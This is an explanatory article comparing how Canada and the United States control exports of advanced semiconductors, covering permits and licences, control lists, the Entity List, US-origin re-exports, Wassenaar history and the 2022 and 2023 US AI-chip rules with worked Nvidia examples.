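# Canadian and US export controls on advanced semiconductors

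## How export controls on chips work in Canada and the United States

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. Canada and the United States both control exports of advanced semiconductors, the equipment that makes them and the technical knowledge behind them. The permission is called a licence in the United States and a permit in Canada. The main US authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and the main Canadian authority is Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. Both governments start from a list of sensitive products and add rules for unlisted products that may end up in a weapons programme. They differ in how much depends on who the buyer is, how many uses the extra rules cover, and how far they announce in advance which applications they will refuse.

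### Advanced chips and their military uses

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, the electronic switches that do all digital computing. Factories make chips by projecting circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, a step called lithography, and by depositing thin films of material on top. An advanced chip has the smallest transistors that factories can produce or very high computing speed. Current policy centres on AI accelerators, which do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and which developers link by the thousand to train a single AI model. The US rules define these accelerators by numerical thresholds, and Canada has proposed to control them too.

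Governments treat these chips as dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The regulatory analysis in the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026), proposed in April, lists the military uses that worry Ottawa: AI-assisted command and control, surveillance, advanced aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Ottawa is also concerned about lithography and deposition machines, because a country needs them to make the fastest processors itself.

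The same processor can train a translation system or help design a missile, and nothing in the chip shows how it will be used. This is the main difficulty with controlling chips, so both countries consider the destination, the buyer and the purpose as well as the product. The Canadian analysis acknowledges that the goods have legitimate civilian uses and proposes reviewing each sale rather than imposing a ban. Canada makes few or none of the most advanced chips, but it also wants to avoid becoming a transit point for exporters elsewhere who are trying to evade their own countries' laws.

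### A shipment from the United States

If a company in California sells a server full of AI accelerators to a cloud provider in Shanghai, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs the sale. Before that Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2013) explained, the Export Administration Act had expired and the government was maintaining dual-use controls under emergency economic powers. The 2018 Act gave those controls a permanent basis. It directs the executive to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, after considering the effect on the US economy. It also exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments before a rule takes effect, which is one reason US chip rules can change quickly. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration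 Regulations (EAR). Arms exports fall under a separate statute and are licensed by a separate office in the State Department.

The exporter first classifies the server. Each entry on the EAR's Commerce Control List has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers containing them are 4A090. A product that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is EAR99, and most EAR99 goods can go to most countries without a licence.

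The next step is to check the destination. Every entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The Commerce Country Chart has countries down the side and those reasons across the top, and a cross where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence. The entries for AI chips also refer to a separate provision that applies to groups of countries, including China. China is also in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, and membership of that group triggers many other provisions.

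The exporter then checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to which exports need a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. To add a name, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. For most listed parties, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as keyboards. A listed party could avoid the list by setting up a subsidiary under another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but in November 2025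 it suspended that extension for a year.

Part 744 of the EAR requires a licence for certain end uses even when the item's classification and destination do not, so the exporter also has to consider what the Shanghai firm and its customers will do with the server.

Even when a licence would normally be required, an exporter can ship without one if a licence exception applies. Exceptions cover temporary exports, replacement parts and shipments to US government agencies abroad, among other cases. The exporter does not have to apply for an exception but must meet all its conditions. Few exceptions cover AI chips bound for China, and a sale to a party on the Entity List can use one only if that party's entry allows it.

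If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. They have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go through a series of committees and, in principle, as far as the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 calendar days, but a case can take longer because time the applicant spends answering questions does not count.

An exporter's chances of getting a licence depend on the review standard, which the EAR set out separately from the licence requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under "case by case" review, they weigh the product, the buyer and the risk of diversion without presuming an outcome. Some provisions carry a presumption of approval, and others a flat policy of denial. Each Entity List entry has its own standard.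 Washington can loosen or tighten trade in a given chip by changing the review standard, without changing the list of controlled goods. The exporter needs a licence either way, but its chances of getting one are quite different.

### The same shipment from Canada

The Government of Canada's *Export and Import Permits Act* (1985) (EIPA) governs chip exports from Canada. Parliament first passed the Act in 1947, and it grew out of wartime powers. It allows the federal cabinet to put an article on the Export Control List (ECL) for any of several purposes. The two that matter for chips are to keep goods of "a strategic nature or value" from places where their use might harm Canada's security, and to carry out an arrangement with other governments. In March 2026 Parliament approved a further ground, the protection of Canada's economic security, but Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report to Parliament*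 for 2025 records no control made on that ground so far. Section 13 of the EIPA forbids anyone to export a listed article, or to transfer listed technology, without a permit.

It takes some work to establish whether the server is on the list. The Government of Canada's *Export Control List* (1989) is a fairly short regulation that sorts goods into numbered groups. Group 1 covers dual-use goods and Group 2 munitions, both under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose participating states keep common lists by consensus. Groups 3 and 4 cover nuclear goods, Group 6 missiles, Group 7 chemical and biological weapons, and Group 9 the conventional arms that Canada reports under the Arms Trade Treaty. Group 8 no longer exists. For most of these groups, the regulation gives no technical detail and refers to the much longer *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List*.

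The law refers to the Guide "as amended from time to time", so it changes when the Guide does. Since June 2021, changes that Canada has accepted in the four multilateral control regimes have taken effect 30 days after Global Affairs Canada publishes a new edition, without a new regulation. The January 2026 edition was due to take effect on 1 May 2026, according to a notice that the customs brokers' association forwarded to its members (CSCB 2026).

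A control that Canada adopts outside those regimes needs a cabinet order and goes into Group 5, which includes logs, peanut butter and blinding laser weapons. Item 5506 in that group covers strategic technology such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment. The April 2026 proposal would add advanced computing chips to item 5506, but the consolidated list current to 26 May 2026 does not include them. Under that list, the Toronto exporter needs a permit mainly if the server meets one of the electronics or computer entries in Group 1, or if it is of US origin and so falls under item 5400. The California exporter, by contrast, is subject to an entry written for AI chips.

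Once an item is in Group 1, the destination matters much less than it does under the US system, because exporting the item to any country except the United States requires a permit. Any product exported to a country on the Government of Canada's *Area Control List* (1981) also needs a permit, but the list contains only North Korea. Canada restricts exports to Russia and several other states through separate sanctions laws, and Global Affairs Canada also applies a policy of presumptive denial to controlled goods for Russia.

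The control lists under the EIPA do not name foreign companies, although Canadian sanctions laws do name some organisations. Otherwise, officials scrutinise the buyer when they read the permit application, which has to identify the consignee. In its *Export and brokering controls handbook* (2019), Global Affairs Canada expects exporters to investigate their foreign customers themselves and describes the official assessment as a further step in that process. Canadian exporters therefore have fewer listed names to check than American exporters and have to rely more on their own judgment.

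Canada's closest equivalent to a US licence exception is the general export permit, an order by which the Minister of Foreign Affairs lets all residents of Canada export specified goods to specified countries on set conditions. General Export Permit No. 41 covers many dual-use goods. Nos. 45 and 46 cover encryption, which is relevant to much modern computing equipment. No. 45 applies to items for developing or producing cryptographic products, and No. 46 applies to finished products for particular consignees. In May 2026, the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending and Repealing Certain Permits and Orders* corrected cross-references in all three permits without changing their scope. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada updates guide to export controls and proposes expanded export controls* notes that no general permit exists for item 5506, so anything in that item generally requires an individual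 permit.

Only a resident of Canada can get an individual permit, though a company with a branch office there counts as a resident. A foreign exporter has to find a resident to apply, and the resident takes legal responsibility for the export. The permit lists the quantity, technical description, destination and consignee, and it can cover several shipments until it expires. Permits for military, dual-use and strategic goods are free.

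The Minister of Foreign Affairs decides whether to issue export permits and has broad discretion over chips. For arms and munitions, the EIPA requires the Minister to refuse a permit where there is a substantial risk of consequences such as serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. For other goods, including chips, the Minister may consider whether the item could serve a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the state, along with any other matter the Minister thinks relevant. According to the Global Affairs Canada handbook, officials check that an export would not harm Canada or its allies, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or breach sanctions. The department also refuses, as a matter of policy, any controlled export that carries a substantial risk of serious gender-based violence. Apart from announced positions such as the one on Russia, chip exporters have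 little guidance comparable to the US review standards.

Canadian permit decisions are quick compared with the US limit. The service standard is 10 business days from a complete application if the permit office can decide alone, and 40 business days if it has to consult outside the office. According to the Canada Gazette, the department is expected to meet these times in 90 per cent of cases.

Canada rarely refuses export applications. In 2025 exporters submitted 5,724 applications for military, dual-use and strategic goods, and Global Affairs Canada denied 11, all for munitions. It had approved 1,153 of the 1,305 applications under Group 1 and 73 of the 107 for strategic goods under Group 5, and had denied none in either group. Applicants withdrew 27 of the Group 5 applications, a quarter of the total, compared with about 2 per cent in Group 1. Some of those applicants may have expected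 a refusal, and others may have lost the sale. The denial rate probably makes the system look more permissive than it is, but these counts cannot show by how much.

### Goods that are on no list

A list has an obvious limit: it covers only what officials thought to put on it. Both countries therefore add end-use controls, which require permission because of what an item is for or who will use it. Canada introduced its version in 2002 and keeps it in item 5505 of the Export Control List, "Goods and Technology for Certain Uses". It applies to any goods or technology, on the list or not, that will serve one of the following:

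- the development, production, handling, operation, maintenance, storage, detection, identification or dissemination of chemical or biological weapons, of nuclear explosive or radiological dispersal devices, or of materials or equipment that could go into such weapons or devices;
- the development, production, handling, operation, maintenance or storage of missiles or other systems capable of delivering those weapons or devices, or of materials or equipment that could go into such missiles or systems;
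- any facility where those activities take place.

Item 5505 can apply in two ways. First, the exporter needs a permit if the properties of the goods, together with anything the exporter has learned from a consignee or another source, would lead a reasonable person to suspect such a use. This rule does not apply where the end use, the final consignee and any intermediaries are all in a group of 29 countries that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. Second, if the Minister determines that such a use is likely, the control applies to every destination. Exporters cannot use a general export permit for anything the item covers.

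Item 5505 does not cover conventional military use, military customers as such, mass surveillance, supercomputing or chip manufacture. Suppose an institute in China wants a Canadian firm's ordinary processor, which meets no other entry on the ECL, for work on torpedo guidance. Item 5505 would not apply unless there was a link to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The Minister could not use a determination to control the export either, because that power covers the same uses. To block the export, the government would have to rely on sanctions law or amend the list.

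Part 744 of the EAR has a much wider reach than item 5505. Its controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological end uses closely match that item. Other rules cover nuclear propulsion for ships, military end uses and end users in China and certain other countries, and military intelligence bodies. A 2022 rule covers supercomputers and factories for advanced chips. Part 744 also contains the Entity List. One section restricts what US citizens, residents and companies may do to support certain weapons and chip-making activities, even where no US product changes hands. BIS can also inform a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence. This power resembles the Canadian Minister's determination but extends well beyond weapons of mass destruction.

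The US rules have gaps too. For China, the rule on military end users covers a set range of products, which includes many ordinary chips and computers but not everything a Chinese army unit might buy. Many of the US rules also depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which the EAR define to include awareness of a high probability. On paper, this is a higher threshold than the Canadian test of what a reasonable person would suspect. Canada therefore requires more vigilance from its exporters, but over a much smaller range of uses. For chips, the range probably matters more, because the military uses that both governments cite are mostly conventional.

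### Technology and software

Both systems cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Process instructions for making a chip can be worth more to a rival than finished chips, and they can be e-mailed abroad. Under the EIPA, technology includes technical data, technical assistance and the information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed article. Disclosing it in any manner from a place in Canada to a place outside Canada is a transfer. Both countries exempt basic or fundamental research and information that is already public.

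Canada defines a transfer by geography, so a conversation between two people in a Toronto laboratory is not a transfer, whatever their nationality. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), however, if an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the disclosure counts as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. Chip companies with international staff may therefore need licences to share controlled technology with their own employees.

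Cloud storage complicates export controls because a company may not know where its files are stored. Global Affairs Canada issued its first guidance on this in November 2025. According to a legal update on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, technology stored abroad counts as disclosed under the guidance if there is a reasonable possibility that someone outside Canada could examine it. A reasonable possibility is more than a remote chance but less than a likelihood, and the test would normally be met if a foreign person holds the decryption keys. BIS has had a more mechanical rule since 2016. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard protects it throughout and the owner does not deliberately store it in Russia or a D:5 country.

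Export controls have more recently extended to AI models. In mid-June 2026, according to Mondaq, the Commerce Department required a licence to export two models by the US company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any destination or any foreign person. It lifted the requirement for select US entities at the end of the month. Canada has not named any specific AI model or system in its controls, which have so far focused on hardware and the tools for making it.

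### The two systems side by side

| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Export and Import Permits Act, first passed in 1947 |
| List of goods | Commerce Control List in the EAR, by ECCN | Export Control List, by group, with technical detail mostly in the Guide |
| Destination | Country chart and country groups | For most dual-use goods, everywhere except the United States; for all goods, North Korea |
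| Buyer | Entity List and other lists of parties | No list of companies under the EIPA; officials assess the consignee, and sanctions laws name some parties |
| Unlisted goods | Part 744: weapons of mass destruction, missiles, military and intelligence users, supercomputers, chip factories | Item 5505: weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems |
| Standing permission | Licence exceptions | General export permits |
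| Who decides | BIS, with the Defense, State and Energy departments | Minister of Foreign Affairs, through Global Affairs Canada |
| Basis of decision | Review standards in the EAR, from presumption of approval to policy of denial | For chips, ministerial discretion and departmental policy |
| Time | Limit of 90 calendar days, with pauses | 10 or 40 business days, in 90 per cent of cases |

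## Trade between the two countries and US-origin goods before 2022

Most dual-use goods can move between Canada and the United States without a licence or permit. The two governments developed this arrangement over several decades, starting with arms production in the Second World War. Under this arrangement alone, a foreign buyer could avoid US controls by ordering US goods through a Canadian reseller. Canada therefore controls the export of US-made goods to other countries, and the United States still applies its own rules to those goods after they reach Canada.

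### How the border opened

In April 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Mackenzie King declared at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that their countries' economic interdependence was the foundation of their war production. The two countries then formed joint committees on economic questions, war production and the coordination of materials, according to a report from that December in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. In a 1945 note, available in the Government of Canada's treaty database, the US government promised to handle the return to peacetime industry in the same spirit.

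This cooperation continued into the Cold War. The Government of Canada's *Exchange of notes (October 26, 1950) between Canada and the United States* gave formal effect to a statement of principles for economic cooperation. The Canadian Commercial Corporation's *Defence Production Sharing Agreement between Canada and the United States of America* (1956) set procedures for contracts that US military departments placed with the Corporation, a state-owned company that sells Canadian suppliers' goods to foreign governments. Parts for a single weapon might cross the border several times, and a licence for each crossing would have slowed production.

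US regulations first exempted arms shipments to Canada from licensing in 1954, according to *Defense Trade* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) describes a "long-standing policy" of requiring no licence for dual-use items exported to Canada for use there. In 1990 Congress required an individual licence for dual-use missile equipment and technology going to any country, but the Commerce Department continued to exempt Canada. Its officials told GAO that the exemption predated the statute and encouraged economic cooperation, and that Congress had never objected to it. GAO found no support for the exemption in the statute or its legislative history. In December 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), which became BIS the following year, opened a review that covered only missile items.

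The exemptions apply to goods that will stay in Canada. Under the EAR, a shipment that passes through Canada on its way elsewhere counts as an export to the final destination. The US arms regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, require a licence before the goods go to Canada if the exporter knows they will continue to another foreign country, even as part of another product.

In the 1990s some companies abused the arms exemption. GAO reported 19 criminal investigations and seizures, including three diversions to China, Iran and Pakistan. In one case, a US defence company used the exemption to ship communications equipment to its own Canadian plant, then sent it on to Pakistan without US approval. The State Department narrowed the exemption in April 1999. Canada responded by extending its controls to everything on the US Munitions List, registering the firms that could receive such goods, and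 requiring US approval before anyone re-exported them. The State Department broadened the exemption again in May 2001, though not for missile items. Canadian firms must still register to receive arms under the exemption, according to the Trade Commissioner Service's *Export controls*.

For arms, the two countries have an explicit agreement that the United States waives the licence and Canada stops the goods from leaving without US consent. The arrangement for dual-use goods is looser. The law firm Gowling WLG's *International trade* describes item 5400 of the Export Control List as respecting US controls on re-exports, but neither that item nor the accompanying general permit mentions any commitment to the United States.

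### Item 5400

Item 5400 covers all US-origin goods and technology that do not appear elsewhere on the list. It has no technical threshold, so American staplers and American servers both need a permit. The Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development's *United States Origin Goods and Technologies* says exporters need a permit regardless of destination. This is slightly too broad, because the regulation excludes exports to the United States.

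The Global Affairs Canada handbook defines "origin" as the country where an item was made, not the country that last shipped it to Canada. A server built in Texas is still of US origin if a Toronto firm buys it from a dealer in Germany, and a server built in Taiwan does not acquire US origin by passing through a warehouse in Ohio. US companies design most of the leading AI chips, but foundries in Taiwan manufacture them. Item 5400 therefore probably does not cover these chips, although the handbook's phrase "manufactured/created" leaves some room to argue that design counts.

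Goods lose their US origin if further processing or manufacture outside the United States results in "a substantial change in value, form or use", or in the production of new goods. The regulation gives no percentage or examples. Repackaging a server or adding memory probably would not change its origin, but building its processors into a medical scanner probably would. The result is less clear if a firm installs specialised software that doubles the server's price.

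Global Affairs Canada advises exporters to apply for a permit if they are in doubt. Exporters can also ask for an advisory opinion, but the opinion does not bind the Minister, and the department sets no deadline for giving one.

The United States applies a different test to products made abroad. Its de minimis rule is based on the share of a product's value that comes from controlled US content. The scanner could therefore fall outside item 5400 and still need a US licence, or fall under item 5400 and not need one.

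Item 5401 covers goods that only pass through Canada. Foreign goods on the list need a permit to leave unless they are in transit with shipping papers from outside Canada that name another country as the final destination. Goods from the United States also need a certified copy of the US export declaration, and its terms must not conflict with the shipping papers.

### General Export Permit No. 12

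Individual permits for everything in item 5400 would be unworkable, so the Minister of Foreign Affairs issued a standing permit, the Government of Canada's *General Export Permit No. 12* (1997). It authorises exports of US-origin goods under item 5400 to any country except Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and any country on the Area Control List. Exporters do not apply for it but write "GEP-12" on the export report if customs law requires one. A 2006 Government of Canada guide described it as one of the most commonly used general permits.

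An older version of item 5400 on the list, in a Government of Canada consolidation, covered "goods that originate in the United States". The current version also covers technology, but the text of the permit, current to June 2026, still authorises only the export of "goods". The Global Affairs Canada handbook applies the permit to both goods and technology, but warns that the law prevails wherever it differs from the handbook. A Canadian firm that e-mails unlisted US technical data abroad is therefore relying more on official practice than on the permit's wording.

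The permit also does little to enforce US rules. It does not exclude China or require the exporter to show that Washington has approved the sale. For most unlisted US goods, Canada requires only a note on a customs form. It has asked for proof of US approval mainly for more sensitive goods. In 2006 Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada told exporters in *Do I need a Permit for the Export of U.S. Origin Goods* that they might have to present a US re-export authorization for US-origin munitions, missile items and certain strategic goods. The document mentioned no such requirement for ordinary dual-use goods or for item 5400.

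### A server resold from Toronto in 2021

Suppose a Toronto company bought a Texas-built server for its own office and decided in 2021 to sell it abroad. Neither country had yet written an entry for AI chips. This is an ordinary business server, below the performance thresholds in Group 1 and with only mass-market encryption. In Canada it falls under item 5400. Its US classification is 4A994, an entry for less powerful computers that requires a licence for few destinations. The original sale to Toronto needed no licence, but the resale is a re-export under US law. The outcome depends on the buyer:

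| Buyer | Canadian law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in Brazil | General Export Permit No. 12 applies | Normally no licence |
| Huawei, in Shenzhen | General Export Permit No. 12 applies | Licence required, because Huawei is on the Entity List |
| A hospital in Cuba | Individual permit required | Licence required under the US embargo |

The sale to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, would be lawful in Canada unless item 5505 or sanctions applied, but it would break US law without a US licence. The Toronto company would be liable even if it had no US office or staff, because the server remains subject to the EAR. According to Global Affairs Canada, the original invoice should carry a statement forbidding diversion contrary to US law, but the handbook leaves exporters to ask their US supplier or the US government what approvals they need.

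Item 5400 would not apply to a more powerful server that exceeded a Group 1 threshold, because that item covers only goods not listed elsewhere. The company would need a Canadian permit under Group 1 for any of the three buyers and might also need a US licence, and neither approval would replace the other. In testimony published by openparliament.ca (2017), a witness complained to a Canadian parliamentary committee that US export permits follow goods into Canada and that Canadian controls then apply when the goods leave as part of a Canadian product.

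If the server had been made in Taiwan, item 5400 would not have applied. US law might still have covered it through the de minimis rule or the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had extended in 2020 to some foreign-made chips for Huawei.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the problem of consensus

The Group 1 thresholds in this example come from a list that both countries share with their allies. The first such lists came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its Western European allies set up in Paris at the start of the Cold War. Canada joined soon afterwards, and Japan followed. CoCom had no treaty, and its members enforced the agreed lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China through their own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to one of those countries generally needed the consent of all the others, so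 the United States could veto an ally's sale.

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The Canadian list still defines Group 1 by reference to the lists that Wassenaar members adopted in Vienna that July, as amended since. The new arrangement had a different purpose. Global Affairs Canada says it promotes transparency and responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use goods and is "not directed against any state or group of states". Russia was a founding member. Each government decides its own export applications, and no member can veto another's sale.

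Changes to the Wassenaar lists require consensus, so one government can block a new control for any reason, including that it expects to be a target of the control or that its own companies sell the product. CoCom also worked by consensus, but its members had a common opponent.

Even without an objection, the process is slow for chips. Experts discuss proposals during the year, a plenary meeting in December adopts those that every member accepts, and each government must then change its own rules. Members did agree on some chip controls in this period. In 2019 they added software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. In 2021 they added software for designing a new type of transistor, called gate-all-around. Both were narrow, and neither covered AI chips as such.

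The discussions are confidential, so it is hard to say how much of the delay Russia caused. Russia had an interest in resisting controls that other members might use against it. That interest became much stronger in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and both Canada and the United States restricted chip exports to it. From then on, any important new chip control needed Russia's agreement, even though such controls were meant to hold Russia back.

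Governments had already begun to introduce export controls on their own. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the US government to identify and control emerging technologies essential to national security. The State Department then had to propose those controls to the multilateral regimes, but the United States could impose them without waiting for agreement. In January 2020, BIS required a licence for certain software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The requirement applied to every destination except Canada.

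Canada was slower to use Group 5 to control chip technology that Wassenaar members had not agreed to control. According to the Canada Gazette, officials consulted the semiconductor and quantum industries several times between 2019 and 2023, and cabinet added the first such items in 2024, after France and Spain had introduced their own controls. Ottawa based the technical limits partly on work Wassenaar members had already done.

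## The US chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed new controls on advanced chip exports to China without waiting for the Wassenaar members to agree. The rule defined the chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the leading AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS replaced this definition, extended the controls to about forty more countries and covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. US policy on AI chips still uses many of the definitions in these two rules.

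### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that the controls were meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence collection and surveillance. BIS said China was using advanced computing systems to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous military systems and refine the calculations behind weapons design.

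The rule's most specific evidence concerned supercomputers. China's National University of Defense Technology had used US-origin processors to build two machines, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which US officials believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. For AI chips, BIS relied more on what the chips could do than on documented cases of misuse. Such a control can apply before any harm occurs, but it depends heavily on how well the rule measures capability.

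BIS created two entries on the Commerce Control List: 3A090 for the chips, and 4A090 for the computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. Related entries covered the software and technology. Exporters needed a licence to send any of these to China, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. The few exceptions were mainly for repairs and software updates to equipment already lawfully in China. BIS expected the new entries to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

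The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule would take effect in stages, with the restrictions on chip-making equipment applying immediately and those on AI chips from 21 October. In January 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to Macau. BIS said it would replace these unilateral controls if one of the multilateral regimes adopted controls of its own.

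A chip fell under the original 3A090 only if it reached two limits:

- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting volatile memory; and
- its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The chips that train a large AI model constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow link can leave fast processors idle. This was the argument for including the link in the test. Both limits were very close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for AI training when BIS wrote the rule. The A100 scores 4,992 on processing, and its link to other A100s runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

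Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two figures. It released the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. The A800 had the same AI computing speed as the A100, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a version of the newer and much faster H100 with the link cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia probably cut the links to 400 rather than just below 600 because the limit applied to all of a chip's connections together. The H800's separate connection to the rest of the server adds 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 528.

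The slower link made training less efficient but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers described scheduling calculations to hide communication delays. The fastest Hopper-generation processors had been on sale in China for months before the rule changed, though with the slower link.

### The new measure of performance

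The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. It replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which was published on 25 October 2023 and mostly took effect on 17 November. BIS had concluded that chips below the original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the data link condition, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption.

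Commenters had also complained that there were several ways to count a chip's operations. A processor might multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, for example, and the 2022 text referred to the longest input or output. BIS replaced the old calculation with Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate calculations the chip can perform each second. In each calculation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These calculations make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each calculation as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

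An exporter can usually calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying the operations per second on its data sheet, in trillions, by the bit length. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 624 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Exporters must calculate TPP from a chip's speed without sparsity, a technique that lets many chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed with sparsity in their data sheets. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, so its TPP is based on 989.5 trillion and comes to 15,832.

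### Performance density and the thresholds

BIS added performance density to keep designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced chips, count toward the area.

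If a designer cut an H100 into five equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,166, well under 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would remain about 19. If the designer cut it into ten, each part would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not need a licence, because the density test starts at 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be more expensive, use more power and reduce speed.

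The revised entry has two tiers. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large systems.

| TPP | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Neither |
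| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Neither |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Neither |

BIS has since amended the entry. For example, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* corrected the entry in February 2025 but did not change these limits. Canada's April 2026 proposal also uses TPP, with a threshold of 6,000.

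The next table applies both rules to Nvidia's data-centre chips, using the company's specifications for the versions that plug directly into an AI server's main board.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions, without sparsity) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
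| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Neither paragraph |

Only the H20's classification depends on performance density. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the 2023 rule and gave it a TPP just 32 points below 2,400. A chip at that level still falls under 3A090.b if its density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia kept the H20's density to 2.9 by using a die of about 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, and leaving much of it idle. The same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence.

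Many servers and chips have encryption functions and so belong in entries for encryption products rather than in 3A090 or 4A090. The 2022 rule covered them with a general phrase about items elsewhere on the list that met the same limits, which exporters found hard to apply. In the 2023 rule, BIS also added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine other entries. An AI server with encryption functions might therefore be classified as 5A992.z and be subject to the same licence requirement as items in 3A090 or 4A090.

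The licence requirement does not extend to deemed exports, although BIS asked for comments on whether to change that.

### Chips for games and other uses outside data centres

A powerful gaming graphics card does much the same arithmetic as an AI accelerator. BIS expected ordinary products to exceed its limits as chips improved, so it excluded any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 5,280, too high for the exclusion. It therefore falls under 3A090.a, and Nvidia made a slower version for China.

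The exclusion depends partly on marketing, which the seller controls. Nothing in the design of gaming cards stops a buyer from putting hundreds of them in a data centre. BIS acknowledged that the wording needed improvement and asked for ways to define such chips more precisely.

BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for gaming chips above the limit and for data-centre chips in 3A090.b. An exporter with a written purchase order from a Chinese customer notifies BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other export control agencies have 25 calendar days to consider the risk. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship without a licence. Further shipments under the same order need no new notification. The exception is not available for military users or uses, and it does not override the Entity List.

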